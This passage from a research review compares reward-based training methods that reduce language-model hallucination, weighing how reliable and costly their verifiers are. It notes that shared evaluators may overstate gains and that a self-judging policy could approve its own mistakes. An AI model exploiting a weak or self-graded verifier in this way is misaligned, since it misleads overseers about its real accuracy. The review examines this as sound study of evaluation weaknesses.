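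With Qwen3-4B as the policy, the share of summaries the judge found hallucinated fell from 7.34% to 1.08%, and the creative-writing score rose from 16.95% to 27.54%. Training only against hallucinations lowered the rate further, to 0.72%, but the responses became shorter and the creative-writing score fell to 9.74%. Yu and colleagues also mix the two kinds of task in changing proportions during training, so the results do not isolate the effect of the reward.

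### How reliable and expensive are the verifiers?

In three of the five projects, the evaluator behind the training signal also graded the main results:

| Project | Source of the training signal | Grader of the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The policy itself, with Wikipedia passages | Qwen2.5-72B |
| Li and Ng | HHEM-2.1 | Known answers and separate judge models |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | The same model |
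| Prasad and colleagues | Probes trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Yu and colleagues | Their 4-billion-parameter judge | The same model |

A shared evaluator is most likely to overstate the improvement in the HARPO results. On RAGTruth's summaries, the judge flagged only 61% of the responses in which people had marked a hallucination, so the true rate after training may be well above 1.08%. Yu and colleagues also warn about the shared evaluator.

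BALTO's evaluator did better in a human check of 90 responses. It caught 92.4% of the unsupported claims, though nearly one in five of the claims it rejected was supported. When it correctly rejected a claim, 94.6% of what it marked as the error was right. This last figure excludes the claims the evaluator misjudged, so it is not comparable with ordinary detection scores.

*SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) scores detectors more strictly, by how many characters they mark in common with RAGTruth's annotators. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 42.9. It found 71% of the hallucinated text, but only 31% of the text it marked was hallucinated according to the annotators. Dong and colleagues' own 4-billion-parameter detector scored 63.3. Yu and colleagues report 50.4 for their judge on the same test set. As in translation, some of the disagreement is probably about where an error begins and ends, but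 BALTO's ablations suggest that marking too much text is harmful.

A small specialized detector could therefore use less compute than a large general model and be more precise. For BALTO, computing rewards took about 32% of each training step. The share-of-claims version of GRPO also has this overhead. Asking the evaluator to identify the exact wrong words added only about 1% to the total time.

Probes are far cheaper than web search. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with search would have cost $344,064. Their system still depends on Gemini's earlier verdicts on five million claims and about 660,000 corrections and retractions, so the saving is largest when a developer reuses the probes for many training runs.

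Wen and colleagues use the policy itself as the verifier, and their Llama model did better this way than with any of three fixed judges. With Qwen2.5-7B as the fixed judge, for example, the model averaged a FactScore of 0.679 and 6.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 0.686 and 17.3 when it judged itself. But they warn that a policy that judges itself could make a mistake and then approve it. The Wikipedia passages reduce this risk only where they cover the claim.
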